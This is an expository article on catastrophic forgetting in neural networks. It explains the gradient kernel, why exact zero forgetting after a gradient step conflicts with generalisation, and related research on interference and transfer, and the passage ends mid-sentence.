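# Zero forgetting after one gradient step: why it conflicts with generalisation, and how the condition is relaxed

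## What does one gradient step change in a network's other predictions?

Zero forgetting is the condition that when training corrects a neural network's prediction for one example, its predictions for all other inputs stay exactly the same. The condition comes from research on continual learning, the study of systems that keep learning from a stream of new data. Ordinary neural networks fail to meet it because of how they store what they have learned.

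A neural network is a function f_w(x) that takes an input x, such as an image or a position in a game, and returns a prediction. The weights w are a long list of numbers adjusted during training. A standard network uses the same weights for every input, so changing them to improve one prediction will generally alter others too. This sharing allows the network to generalise, or give sensible predictions for inputs outside its training data, but it also means that an update can make old predictions worse.

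### Catastrophic forgetting

McCloskey and Cohen (1989), in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, showed how severely new training can damage earlier learning. They trained a network on the 17 single-digit addition facts that involve a one (1 + 1 through 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 through 1 + 9) until it had thoroughly learned them, then trained it on the 17 facts that involve a two. According to the review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five learning trials on the twos. Five more trials brought them down to 1%, and by 15 trials the network got none right.

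Catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference, is the sudden and near-complete loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. People also forget old material as they learn new material, but more slowly. French contrasts the network with a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, in which volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first list faded gradually. McCloskey and Cohen, and Ratcliff in a separate paper, suspected that the network forgets so abruptly because of the single set of shared weights that also lets it generalise.

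Counting wrong answers is a coarse way to measure forgetting. The early experiments treated a pattern as forgotten once the network's output differed too much from the learned one. French reports later work by Hetherington and Seidenberg in which networks that had failed this test could often, though not always, relearn the old patterns very quickly. A finer measure is how much the network's predictions change. *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) defines forgetting as the change in a network's outputs on an old task after it trains on a new one, and tries to predict that change before the new training begins. The same measure works when the new training is a single gradient step on a single example.

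### The one-step formula

Suppose a network receives an input x_t at time step t, along with the correct answer y. A loss function L measures how wrong the network's prediction f is, and L′ denotes the derivative of L with respect to f at x_t. A common choice for L is half the squared error, ½(f − y)², for which L′ is the signed error f − y.

Write ∇f(x) for the gradient of the output at x with respect to the weights. It is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the output at x would rise if that weight rose. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss at x_t is L′ times ∇f(x_t). A step of gradient descent moves the weights against this gradient, by an amount that the learning rate α sets:

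Δw = −α · L′ · ∇f(x_t)

Now take any input x, whether or not it resembles x_t. For a small step, the output at x changes by roughly the sum, over all the weights, of each weight's movement times the sensitivity of the output at x to that weight. This sum is the inner product of ∇f(x) and Δw. Putting in the expression for Δw gives

change in f at x ≈ −α · L′ · K(x, x_t), where K(x, x_t) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x_t)

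He and Su (2019) derive the formula this way in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, and Lan and Mahmood (2023) start their analysis of forgetting from it in *Elephant Neural Networks*. The learning rate and the error at x_t are the same for every x, so to first order, K alone determines how the effect of a correction varies across inputs.

### The gradient kernel

The function K is the gradient kernel. To compute it, one multiplies each weight's influence on the output at x by its influence on the output at x_t, then adds up the products. The two outputs move in the same direction if the sum is positive and in opposite directions if it is negative. The sum can be zero because no weight influences both outputs, or because the products cancel.

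Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named K the neural tangent kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, and most papers use that name. They proved that as a network's layers grow infinitely wide, K approaches a fixed function that stays constant during training. In a finite network, K changes with the weights, so two inputs whose kernel value is zero at one step may affect each other a few steps later.

Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, treat the kernel as a measure of how similarly the network treats two inputs. If a step along the gradient moves the output at x_t by a small amount ε, it moves the output at x by about ε · K(x, x_t) / K(x_t, x_t). When this ratio is near 1, the step cannot move one output without moving the other by about as much. The ratio can also exceed 1. Dividing K by the lengths of both gradients instead gives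 a correlation between −1 and 1, but discards the size of the effect.

Their paper also shows what makes K large. In a network whose connections each have a separate weight, K is a sum over neurons. Each term multiplies a neuron's activity on x by its activity on x_t, and then by a factor for how much the neurons it feeds matter to both outputs. K is therefore large when the two inputs excite the same neurons and their outputs depend on those neurons in similar ways. Convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position in an image, so two images can have a large K if their activities match on a weighted average over positions, even if they differ at individual positions.

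The kernel's value at the new example also gives the speed at which the network learns that example. Its value at an old input gives the interference, and its value at a related input gives the transfer, meaning how much learning one thing helps with another. Bindra and Panwar (2026), in *Novelty geometry, plasticity locus, and interference in hierarchical neural networks*, work out the kernel layer by layer for deep linear networks, which stack several layers of weights with no nonlinear function between them.

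The first-order formula leaves out a second-order term, ½ Δw · H(x) Δw, where H(x) is the Hessian of the output at x. The Hessian is the matrix of the output's second derivatives with respect to every pair of weights, and it describes how the sensitivities change as the weights move. Δw is proportional to the learning rate α, so this term shrinks with α². For example, the network f = u · v · x has two weights, u and v, which both start at 1. One gradient step at x_t = 1 towards a target of 2, with α = 0.1, raises each weight to 1.1. The first-order formula gives a change in output of 0.2x, but the true change is 0.21x, since 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. Halving the learning rate reduces the difference from 0.01x to 0.0025x.

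The one-step formula is exact when the output is linear in the weights, because the Hessian is then zero. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) point out in *On the linearity of large non-linear models* that this is also the only case in which the kernel stays constant. They also show that in wide networks with a linear output layer, the Hessian shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the width, while the gradient keeps its size. A nonlinear function on the output breaks this pattern, and a narrow layer in the middle generally does too.

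Small residual changes to other predictions matter more over many steps. Bindra and Panwar give an example of a network with three linear layers in which the kernel between the new input and an old one starts at zero, so the first step does not change the old output. But that step opens a path through the network for the new input, and later updates along this path do change the old output. By the end of training, the squared change in the old output is 1.46. A zero kernel guarantees only that one small step from the current weights will leave the old output unchanged.

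### Error correction and zero forgetting

Lan and Mahmood assume that the current prediction at x_t is wrong, so that L′ is not zero, and require the kernel to meet two conditions.

Error correction requires that K(x_t, x_t), the squared length of the gradient at x_t, is not zero. It is zero only if no weight has any first-order influence on the output there, in which case the gradient step leaves the error unchanged. Otherwise, a small enough step moves the prediction towards the target. For the half-squared loss, the step removes a fraction of about α · K(x_t, x_t) of the error.

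Zero forgetting requires that K(x, x_t) = 0 for every x other than x_t, so that the correction leaves every other prediction unchanged to first order. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (Lan, Vasan and Mahmood, 2025) restates both conditions for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards.

Zero forgetting is far stronger than its name suggests because it applies to "every x". McCloskey and Cohen tested their network on 17 sums it had learned, and a condition built to match their experiment would protect only those sums. Zero forgetting protects the output at every input the network could receive, including inputs that appear in no training set. The network has learned no answer for those inputs that it could forget, and its output there may be wrong, but the condition still keeps that output unchanged.

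Lan and Mahmood regard zero forgetting as the much harder condition to satisfy, especially for nonlinear models, and they relax it to cover only inputs dissimilar to x_t. They also attribute forgetting to violations of this condition. For a single small step, forgetting at x does require a violation to first order, because if K(x, x_t) is zero, the prediction at x has no first-order change. But a violation need not cause forgetting, because a nonzero kernel means only that the prediction at x moves, and it may move towards the truth.

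### A table and a line

Two very small models show the range of possible behaviour. Both start with all weights at zero, so they predict 0 everywhere. Each takes one gradient step on the loss ½(f − y)² at x_t = 1, where the target is y = 1. The derivative L′ is therefore 0 − 1 = −1, and the prediction at any x changes by α · K(x, 1).

The simpler model is a lookup table, with a separate weight for each input. The prediction at x is the weight stored for x, so its gradient has a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere. K is therefore 1 when x = x_t and 0 otherwise, so the table satisfies both error correction and zero forgetting. With α = 0.5, the entry for x = 1 rises to 0.5 and the other entries stay the same.

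The other model is a straight line, f = wx + b, whose two weights are shared by all inputs. Its gradient at x is (x, 1), so K(x, 1) = x + 1. At the corrected input, x = 1, the kernel is 2, twice the table's value, so a learning rate of α = 0.25 produces the same correction of 0.5. The step sets w and b to 0.25 each, which changes the prediction at x by 0.25(x + 1). Both models are linear in their weights, so these figures are exact.

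| Input x | Change in the lookup table | K(x, 1) for the line | Change in the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | −4 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 (corrected) | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 11 | 2.75 |

The prediction at x = 10 moves five and a half times as far as the one the step was meant to correct. He and Su give the general ratio for linear networks, which for this line is (x + 1)/2 and grows without limit as x increases. The gradients at 10 and at 1 point in different directions (their cosine similarity is about 0.77), but the gradient at 10 is about seven times as long, which more than makes up for the difference in direction. At x = −1, which is much nearer to the corrected input, the prediction does not change. Both weights affect the output there, but raising w lowers it by exactly as much as raising b by the same amount increases it.

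Whether the change at x = 10 is harmful depends on the right answers, and the kernel contains no information about those. If the true rule is y = x, the step has improved the prediction at 10 by moving it from 0 to 2.75, even though it never used that input. It has also made the prediction at x = 0 wrong, where it was correct before. If the right answer is 1 everywhere, the prediction at 0 has improved, while the one at 10 has overshot and is further off than before. If the right answer is 1 at x = 1 and 0 everywhere else, every change outside the corrected input is harmful, so the lookup table does better because it changes only the prediction at that input.

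This problem arises in reinforcement learning when an agent estimates how good each state is. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it a generalization dilemma. When the estimates are stored in a table, the updates are independent and the estimates can converge to the exact values. With shared weights, improving the estimate for one state can worsen the estimates for others, but it can also speed up learning by improving the estimates for similar states.

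## When can an update leave every other prediction exactly unchanged?

The lookup table and the straight line are both linear in their weights, but only the lookup table kept its other predictions fixed, so linearity can't explain the difference. Lan and Mahmood write that in tabular cases "this property may hold by sacrificing the generalization ability of deep neural networks". Their example is a linear function of one-hot inputs. A one-hot vector has a 1 in one position and zeros everywhere else, so multiplying it by a list of weights picks out one weight. Lan and colleagues repeat the quoted sentence in their later paper on reinforcement learning.

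Some nonlinear models with shared weights achieve exact zero forgetting, and some linear models forget. The remark above therefore does not extend to a rule that only tabular or linear models can achieve it, and neither paper claims that it does. The small examples that show this are elementary calculations, not published results, except where a source is named.

### Linear models

Suppose the model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ starts with both weights at zero and takes one gradient step on the input (1, 0) with a target of 1, using the half-squared loss and a learning rate of 0.5. The gradient of f with respect to the weights is the input, so the step raises w₁ to 0.5 and leaves w₂ at zero. The prediction at (1, 0) rises to 0.5, and so does the prediction at (1, 1), because both depend on w₁. Only inputs with x₁ = 0, such as (0, 1), keep their old predictions.

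The same reasoning applies to every linear model f = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is a fixed list of features of the input. The gradient is φ(x), so the kernel is φ(x) · φ(x_t). Error correction requires every feature vector to be non-zero, and zero forgetting requires the feature vectors of different inputs to be orthogonal. One-hot vectors meet both requirements, but most feature vectors do not.

Inputs with orthogonal feature vectors can still share weights. For the straight line, the inputs 1 and −1 have the orthogonal feature vectors (1, 1) and (−1, 1), so the step at x = 1 left the prediction at −1 unchanged.

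A linear model with zero forgetting acts as a lookup table whose entries are the values w · φ(x), one for each input x. Because the feature vectors are orthogonal, a gradient step on one input changes only that input's entry. The entries change at different speeds, each in proportion to the squared length of its feature vector.

A model can also be linear in its inputs without being linear in its weights. Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, use this distinction to show that two models can represent the same functions but forget differently. They compare a plain linear model, f = w · x, with a network of two linear layers, f = v · Ux, where U is a matrix of weights and v a list of weights. They train each model on one task until its loss is zero, then on a second task whose inputs are all orthogonal to those of the first. The plain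 model forgets nothing, however many steps it takes on the second task.

The two-layer network can forget because the tasks share v. Training on the second task changes U only in directions that don't affect the network's outputs on the first task's inputs, but it also changes v, which does affect those outputs. Mirzadeh and colleagues prove that the network must forget something if v ends up different from its starting value, the hidden layer has no more neurons than the first task has examples, and the hidden activations for the first task's inputs span all of the layer's dimensions.

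Lan and Mahmood's example, a linear function of one-hot inputs, leaves other predictions unchanged only if the function is also linear in its weights. A network with one hidden neuron, f = v(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂), is linear in its inputs but not in its weights. With all three weights at 1, it predicts 1 for both one-hot inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1). A gradient step on (1, 0) towards a target of 2, with a learning rate of 0.1, raises v and u₁ to 1.1. The prediction for (1, 0) becomes 1.21, but the prediction for (0, 1) also rises, from 1 to 1.1, because it depends on v. A single-layer model with the same starting predictions would still predict 1 for (0, 1) after a step on (1, 0).

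### Nonlinear models

A nonlinear model can meet the condition if each input has its own weight. One example is a lookup table with f(x) = w_x + w_x³, where w_x is the weight stored for x. No other prediction depends on w_x, so updates at x leave the others exactly unchanged, whatever the step size or number of steps. The derivative with respect to w_x is 1 + 3w_x², which is never less than 1, so the model can always correct an error. For example, a step from w_x = 0 towards a target of 1 with a learning rate of 0.5 raises the weight to 0.5 and the prediction to 0.625.

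Without the linear term in that formula, f(x) = w_x³ would have zero derivative at w_x = 0, so a gradient step from there would not correct the error.

Separate weights are sufficient for zero forgetting but not necessary, even in nonlinear models. Suppose a model has two inputs, A and B, and predicts g(w₁ + w₂) for A and g(w₁ − w₂) for B, where g(z) = z + z³. A gradient step on A changes both weights by the same amount, which leaves w₁ − w₂ and the prediction for B exactly unchanged. A step on B changes the weights by equal and opposite amounts, which leaves the prediction for A exactly unchanged. The model is nonlinear and both inputs use both weights, so it is a counterexample to the rule that nonlinear models need separate weights. However, it becomes a nonlinear table if its parameters are taken to be the sum and difference of the weights.

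Some continual learning methods use separate weights for each task. Mirzadeh and colleagues describe expansion-based methods, which add a new module to the network for each new task and so can achieve zero forgetting by construction. However, the memory these methods need can grow faster than the number of tasks. They also prevent forgetting only between tasks. Within a module, examples from the same task still share weights, so an update on one can change the predictions for the others.

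### Inputs that vary continuously

The examples so far have used a few separate inputs, but many real inputs, such as temperatures or a robot's joint angles, vary continuously. For these inputs, a short argument rules out zero forgetting in any continuous model.

Let D(x) be the prediction at x after an update minus the prediction before it. If both versions of the model are continuous in x, then D is continuous too. The update corrected the prediction at x_t, so D(x_t) is not zero. Because D is continuous, it is also nonzero throughout some neighbourhood of x_t, so the update has changed the prediction at every input in that neighbourhood.

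The argument uses only the definition of continuity and does not involve the kernel, so it applies to any learning rule, any step size, and both linear and nonlinear models. It covers standard neural networks because they are built from continuous functions, such as the ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise.

A limit on the model's steepness sets a minimum size for the neighbourhood, which continuity alone does not. Suppose moving the input by a distance r can change the output by at most 2r, both before and after the update. The change D can then fall by at most 4r between x_t and an input at distance r. If the update moved the prediction at x_t by 0.5, it must also have moved the prediction at every input less than 0.125 from x_t. A steeper model could confine the change to a smaller region.

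A similar argument applies to the kernel. If the gradients at x and x_t are orthogonal, the distance between them is at least the length of the gradient at x_t, by Pythagoras' theorem. In a network with smooth activation functions, the gradient varies continuously with the input, so inputs very close to x_t have gradients much closer than that to the gradient at x_t, and their kernel with x_t cannot be zero. In a ReLU network, the gradient can jump at inputs where a neuron switches on or off, but the output remains continuous, so the argument about D still holds.

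*Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (2024) gives a related kernel argument for random networks with inputs on a sphere. For two inputs a distance δ apart, the outputs of a hidden layer with d₁ neurons differ, with high probability, by at most a constant times δ√d₁. This bound is one step in showing that a network's gradients at two nearby inputs are almost the same.

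A table that divides a continuous range into cells still changes other predictions when one is corrected. If all temperatures between 20 and 21 degrees share one entry, correcting the prediction for 20.5 degrees also changes the prediction for 20.6. To avoid this, the table would need a separate entry for every real number, and its predictions would have to be allowed to change abruptly between neighbouring inputs.

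The continuity argument does not apply to isolated inputs, which have no other inputs arbitrarily close to them. Letters of the alphabet and positions in a board game are isolated. Strictly speaking, so are digital images, because a pixel's brightness can take only a limited number of values. The steepness limit can still be informative for images. With 256 brightness levels on a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.125 includes images that differ from the corrected one by up to 31 levels in a single pixel.

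### Counting inputs and weights

The number of weights sets a different limit for isolated inputs. Suppose a model has a single output and P weights, and zero forgetting and error correction must both hold whichever of n inputs the next update corrects. Each input has a gradient, a list of P numbers. Error correction requires all n gradients to be non-zero, and zero forgetting requires every pair to be orthogonal. A P-dimensional space contains at most P non-zero, mutually orthogonal vectors, so n cannot exceed P.

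The limit holds because non-zero, pairwise orthogonal vectors are linearly independent. If a weighted sum of them is zero, taking its inner product with any one of the vectors leaves only that vector's coefficient times its squared length, so every coefficient must be zero. A lookup table reaches the limit because it has exactly one weight per input, and no other single-output model can do better.

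The words "whichever of n inputs" are essential. If only one particular input ever needed correcting, two weights would be enough to protect the predictions for a million others. The model could use w₁ for that input and w₂ for all the rest, so the correction would change only w₁. But correcting any of the million would change w₂, which would change the predictions for all of them.

If a model has m outputs and must be able to correct each of them separately, every input takes up m directions, so the limit falls to P/m inputs.

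These limits are small next to the number of possible inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences. A language model with a trillion weights could satisfy the two conditions for less than 1% of them, even if only one of its outputs mattered. There are about 10²³⁶ possible images of 28 by 28 pixels in which each pixel is either black or white.

The same count appears in research on memorisation. *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (Bombari, Amani and Mondelli, 2022) arranges the kernel values for n inputs in an n-by-n matrix. The paper points out that when there are far more inputs than parameters, this matrix has no inverse, because some gradients are combinations of others. Zero forgetting together with error correction would make the matrix diagonal, with positive numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere,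 and such a matrix always has an inverse. It follows that the two conditions cannot both hold for all n inputs in this case, although the paper itself is about whether a network can fit its training data.

Similar limits apply to particular networks. In *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2020), the gradients of a two-layer network with N neurons and d-dimensional inputs can be independent for n inputs only if Nd is at least n. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves that, for networks learning addition modulo p, the kernel matrix must be singular if the hidden layer has fewer than n/(3p) neurons.

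These papers also show that networks can come close to the limit if the gradients only have to be linearly independent, which is a weaker requirement than orthogonality. Bombari and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of deep networks with random initial weights, the matrix of inner products between gradients is safely invertible once the number of parameters is about equal to the number of training examples, up to logarithmic factors. The network can then fit any set of labels, but a gradient step on one example can still change its predictions for others.

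In the linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) have independent gradients, but their kernel value is 1, so a gradient step on (1, 0) changes both predictions. If the prediction at (1, 0) is 0.5 too low, a different learning rule could correct it by raising w₁ by 0.5 and lowering w₂ by 0.5, which leaves the prediction at (1, 1) unchanged. But that update would change the prediction at (0, 1), which the gradient step leaves unchanged. Protecting a chosen finite set of inputs in this way is far easier than protecting every input. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) applies this kind of correction within each batch of training examples and describes it as computationally expensive.

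### Very wide and very deep networks

The kernel of an ordinary nonlinear network can approach that of a lookup table in a mathematical limit. *Order and Chaos* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2019) studies how the kernel of a fully connected network with infinitely wide layers changes as the number of layers grows. The paper restricts the inputs to a sphere and divides the kernel by the lengths of the two gradients, which gives a correlation.

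The outcome depends on a number r, which measures how steep the activation function is on average:

r = (1 − β²) · E[σ′(z)²]

Here σ′ is the derivative of the activation function σ, z is a random number from a standard normal distribution, E is the average over z, and β sets the strength of the biases, the constants that each neuron adds to its input. The activation function is scaled so that the average of σ(z)² is 1.

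If r is below 1, the correlation approaches 1 for every pair of inputs as layers are added, so correcting one prediction moves all of them. If r is above 1, the correlation between two inputs that are neither identical nor opposite is at most C · h^L, where L is the number of layers, C is a constant and h is less than 1. If C were 1 and h were 0.5, ten layers would bring the correlation below 0.001. As the number of layers goes to infinity, the correlation becomes 0 for these pairs and remains 1 between an input and itself, as in a table.

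Standard ReLU networks with biases have r below 1. Jacot and colleagues show that shifting and rescaling a nonlinear activation function so its output averages zero can raise r above 1 if the biases are weak enough. They add that a large r makes training fast but limits generalisation.

This result is consistent with both earlier arguments. An infinitely wide network has infinitely many weights, so the counting argument sets no limit on the number of inputs. An infinitely deep network can have a kernel that jumps from 1 to 0 between neighbouring inputs. At any finite depth the kernel is continuous, so an update on x_t also changes the predictions for inputs close enough to x_t.

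### First-order and exact zero forgetting

For a linear model, the one-step formula is exact and the kernel is constant, so if the kernel between two inputs is zero, training on one never changes the prediction on the other. For a nonlinear model, a zero kernel rules out only the first-order change in the prediction.

A gradient step can change a prediction even when the kernel is zero, as a model with one weight shows. Let f(x_t) = w and f(x) = w², with w = 0. The gradients are 1 at x_t and 0 at x, so the kernel between them is zero. A step on x_t towards a target of 1, with a learning rate of 0.5, moves the weight to 0.5. This raises f(x_t) from 0 to 0.5, but it also raises f(x) from 0 to 0.25. At the new weight the gradient at x is 1, so the kernel is no longer zero and the next step will change f(x) to first order.

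This example violates the error-correction requirement at x, because the gradient there is zero. Adding a second weight fixes that but doesn't prevent the forgetting. Let f(x) = w₂ + w₁² and f(x_t) = w₁, with both weights starting at zero. The gradients are now (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are non-zero and orthogonal, as in a table with two entries. The same step on x_t still moves f(x) to 0.25.

Mirzadeh and colleagues use the mean value theorem to give an exact formula for how one gradient step on a new task changes the loss on an old task. The change equals minus the learning rate times the inner product of the new task's gradient at the starting weights and the old task's gradient at some point between the starting weights and the updated ones. The old loss can therefore change even if the two gradients are orthogonal at the starting weights. If the inner product stays close to zero throughout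 the region that a step can reach, the old loss can rise only slightly.

The same theorem applies to predictions. In the one-weight example, the intermediate point is w = 0.25, where the gradient of w² is 0.5. Multiplying this by 0.5, the distance the weight moved, gives 0.25, the true change in w².

A prediction can also remain exactly unchanged by coincidence, even when the kernel is nonzero. Suppose f(x_t) = w and f(x) = w − w², so the kernel at w = 0 is 1. A step on x_t towards a target of 1 with a learning rate of 1 takes w to 1, where f(x) is again 0, but a learning rate of 0.5 would move f(x) to 0.25. If a prediction stays the same for every sufficiently small learning rate, the kernel must be zero.

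Even a kernel that is zero at all weights does not guarantee exact zero forgetting. For example, a model with two inputs, A and B, can have the predictions f(A) = (w₁² − w₂²)/2 and f(B) = w₁w₂. The gradients are (w₁, −w₂) and (w₂, w₁), and their inner product, w₁w₂ − w₂w₁, is zero for all weights. Both gradients are non-zero unless both weights are zero, so the model satisfies the two first-order conditions at all other weights. It does so even though it is nonlinear and both predictions use both weights.

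Both weights start at 1, so f(A) = 0 and f(B) = 1. One step on A towards a target of 1, with a learning rate of 0.1, changes the weights to 1.1 and 0.9. This raises f(A) to 0.2 and lowers f(B) to 0.99. Taking two steps at half that learning rate instead brings f(A) to about 0.19 and f(B) to about 0.995, which roughly halves the change in f(B). In the limit of infinitely small steps, f(B) would not change. The nonlinear table does not need this limit, because updating one entry changes no weight that another prediction uses.

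## Why does zero forgetting prevent generalisation?

When a lookup table learns the answer for one input, its answers for all other inputs do not improve. Lan and colleagues mention this drawback of zero forgetting only briefly, but it applies to every model that meets the condition, linear or nonlinear.

Suppose a network starts with the function f₀ and takes T training steps, on the inputs x₁ to x_T. Each step changes only the prediction at the input it trains on. For any input x not among x₁ to x_T, the network therefore still predicts f₀(x) after all T steps, regardless of the learning rate, the loss function or the order of the examples.

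The starting function f₀ does not depend on the training data, so the predictions for unseen inputs don't either. If two networks start with the same weights and train on the same inputs, one with correct labels and the other with scrambled labels, they will make the same predictions on every input outside the training set. With random starting weights and ten equally common classes, accuracy on new inputs stays at about 10% however many examples the network learns.

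If the condition holds only to first order, predictions for unseen inputs can drift through second-order effects, but the total drift shrinks towards zero as the steps get smaller.

*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) likewise states that an agent can generalise to unseen states only if updates on training states change its behaviour in those unseen states. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) adds that networks with zero interference between states "will not extrapolate at all". Both works use "interference" for any effect of an update on other predictions, harmful or helpful.

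### The kernel-regression formula

A formula for the fully trained network leads to the same conclusion. The formula holds when the kernel stays fixed during training, as it does in linear models and infinitely wide networks.

Each gradient step on a training input x_i moves the weights along ∇f(x_i), so the total movement is a weighted sum of the training gradients, with coefficients a = (a₁, …, a_n). This changes the prediction at x by a₁K(x, x₁) + … + a_nK(x, x_n), or k(x)ᵀa, where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each training input.

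To fit the targets y exactly, the changes at the training inputs must equal y − f₀, the amounts by which the initial predictions fell short. If K without arguments stands for the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, this requires Ka = y − f₀. Solving for a, when K has an inverse, gives

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀)

The training targets affect the prediction at x only through k(x). Under zero forgetting, every entry of k(x) is zero for an unseen input x, so the formula returns f₀(x).

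For the straight line from the earlier example, trained only on x = 1 with a target of 1, k(x) is x + 1 and K is 2. The trained line is (x + 1)/2, which predicts 5.5 at x = 10, while the lookup table still predicts 0 there. Lyle and colleagues prove a similar result for reinforcement learning with a fixed kernel: training changes the value estimates of states left out of training only through the kernel values between those states and the training states.

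Memorising points without generalising can leave the average error unchanged. Suppose a learner initially predicts 0 everywhere and memorises points of sin(πx) for x between 0 and 2, a curve that Lan and Mahmood also use in a streaming experiment. It still predicts 0 at every x it has not stored, so its squared error there is sin²(πx) = (1 − cos 2πx)/2. This averages 0.5 over the interval, the same as before training. Storing more points does not reduce the average, because any finite set of points has zero total length.

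### What shared features add

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, compare two small data sets that differ in a single feature. They train a linear model with six weights, all starting at zero, on four examples with targets of 1 or −1, and test it on a fifth.

In the "random" data set, each example has one non-zero feature that no other example has. The feature's value is 1 or −1, matching the target. The gradients are orthogonal, so gradient descent fits the four training examples separately by raising each of their weights to 1. The fifth example depends on a weight that training never changes, so the model predicts 0 for it.

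The "real" data set has the same features plus a sixth, which also matches the target in every example. All four training examples push the sixth weight in the same direction, so it grows four times as fast as each of the four individual weights. Training ends with the sixth weight at 0.8 and the individual weights at 0.2. The model predicts −0.8 for the fifth example, whose target is −1. It generalises because the kernel between the fifth example and each training example is 1 or −1 instead of 0.

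In *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020) came close to the "random" case with real images. They trained two-layer networks with a sine activation function on three image data sets and varied only σ, the standard deviation of the first layer's initial weights. They proved that the average inner product of the hidden activations for two inputs a distance d apart is at most h · exp(−σ²d²/2), where h is the number of hidden neurons. At d = 1, raising σ from 1 to 5 reduces the exponential factor from about 0.61 to about 0.000004.

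As σ grew, the networks still reached perfect accuracy on the training images, but their accuracy on test images fell towards chance. With the more common ReLU activation, a larger σ also reduced test accuracy, but by less. The bound covers only the output layer's contribution to the kernel at the start of training.

### Transfer and interference

The effect of an update on the loss at another input follows from the one-step formula. For a small step, the loss at x changes by its derivative there, L′(x), times the change in the prediction:

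change in loss at x ≈ −α · K(x, x_t) · L′(x) · L′(x_t)

If the product of the last three factors is positive, the loss at x falls, which is called transfer; if it is negative, the loss rises, which is called interference. This product equals the inner product of the two loss gradients. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) uses that inner product to define the two effects. The rule is symmetric, so if a small step on one example helps another, a small step on the second also helps the first.

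The outcome depends on more than the sign of the kernel. The table below applies the rule to the straight line's step at x = 1, with α = 0.25, when the true answer is y = x. Both weights start at zero, so L′(x) = −x and L′(1) = −1.

| Input x | L′(x) | K(x, 1) | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5 | −4 | −5 | −4.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +0.03 |
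| 10 | −10 | 11 | −27.5 | −23.7 |

At x = −5 the kernel is negative, but the update still helps because the prediction needed to move in the opposite direction. At x = 0 the prediction was already correct, so any movement does harm, though the first-order estimate doesn't capture this. Setting the kernel to zero would prevent the small harm at −0.5 and 0, but would also remove the much larger gains at −5 and 10.

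The sign rule holds only for small enough steps. If the right answer were 1 everywhere, the rule would predict a lower loss at x = 10, but this step overshoots and raises the loss from 0.5 to about 1.5. With a tenth of the learning rate, the loss would fall to about 0.26.

Riemer and colleagues argue that less weight sharing reduces the potential for both interference and transfer. They object to methods that only protect old learning, because a network that keeps learning also needs transfer to future examples. Their training objective rewards positive inner products between the loss gradients of different examples, so the network shares weights where sharing helps and separates them where it does harm.

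### Stiffness

*Stiffness* (Fort, Nowak and colleagues, 2019) measured how often a small gradient step on one example also lowers the loss on another, in image classifiers and the language model BERT. The paper calls such a pair of examples stiff. Sign stiffness is the average sign of the inner product of the two examples' loss gradients, and cosine stiffness is the average cosine of the angle between them.

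They trained fully connected and convolutional networks on four image data sets, froze the weights at different stages, and computed gradients for pairs of images. The pairs came from fixed subsets of about 500 images for data sets with ten classes and about 3,000 for the one with 100 classes. The results were similar whether the pairs contained only training images, only validation images, or one of each.

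At the start of training, a step on one image helped other images of the same class but had no consistent effect on images of other classes. Stiffness between classes then rose as the network learned. Once the network began to overfit, stiffness fell towards zero both within and between classes, even for pairs of training images. Fort and colleagues also trained BERT to judge how pairs of sentences relate. Its stiffness within classes also fell towards zero, while its stiffness between classes started negative and rose towards zero.

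This pattern fits the proof, because updates stopped improving performance on other examples as the networks started to memorise. But an average of zero does not show that each update leaves performance on other examples unchanged, since improvements on some pairs can cancel out declines on others.

Fort and colleagues also measured how far the benefit of an update reaches. They defined the distance between two images as one minus the cosine of the angle between them, and fitted a straight line to stiffness against distance for images of the same class. The distance at which the line crosses zero, which they call the dynamical critical length, shrank during training. At the same training loss, networks trained with higher learning rates had a shorter critical length but were equally accurate, so a shorter reach did not always mean worse generalisation.

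### Interference in temporal difference learning

In temporal difference (TD) learning, an agent estimates the value of each state, meaning the total reward it can expect from there on. The target for a state is the reward the agent just received plus its estimate of the next state's value, usually discounted slightly. The targets therefore change as the agent learns.

Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, compared such agents with ordinary classifiers on the SVHN and CIFAR-10 image datasets. The classifiers saw whole images. The agents started with an 8-by-8-pixel window at the centre, and at each step could move the window or guess the class. An episode ended after a correct guess or 20 steps. The experiments varied the networks' width and depth and the number of training images, from 20 to 50,000. Each setting was run at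 least three times.

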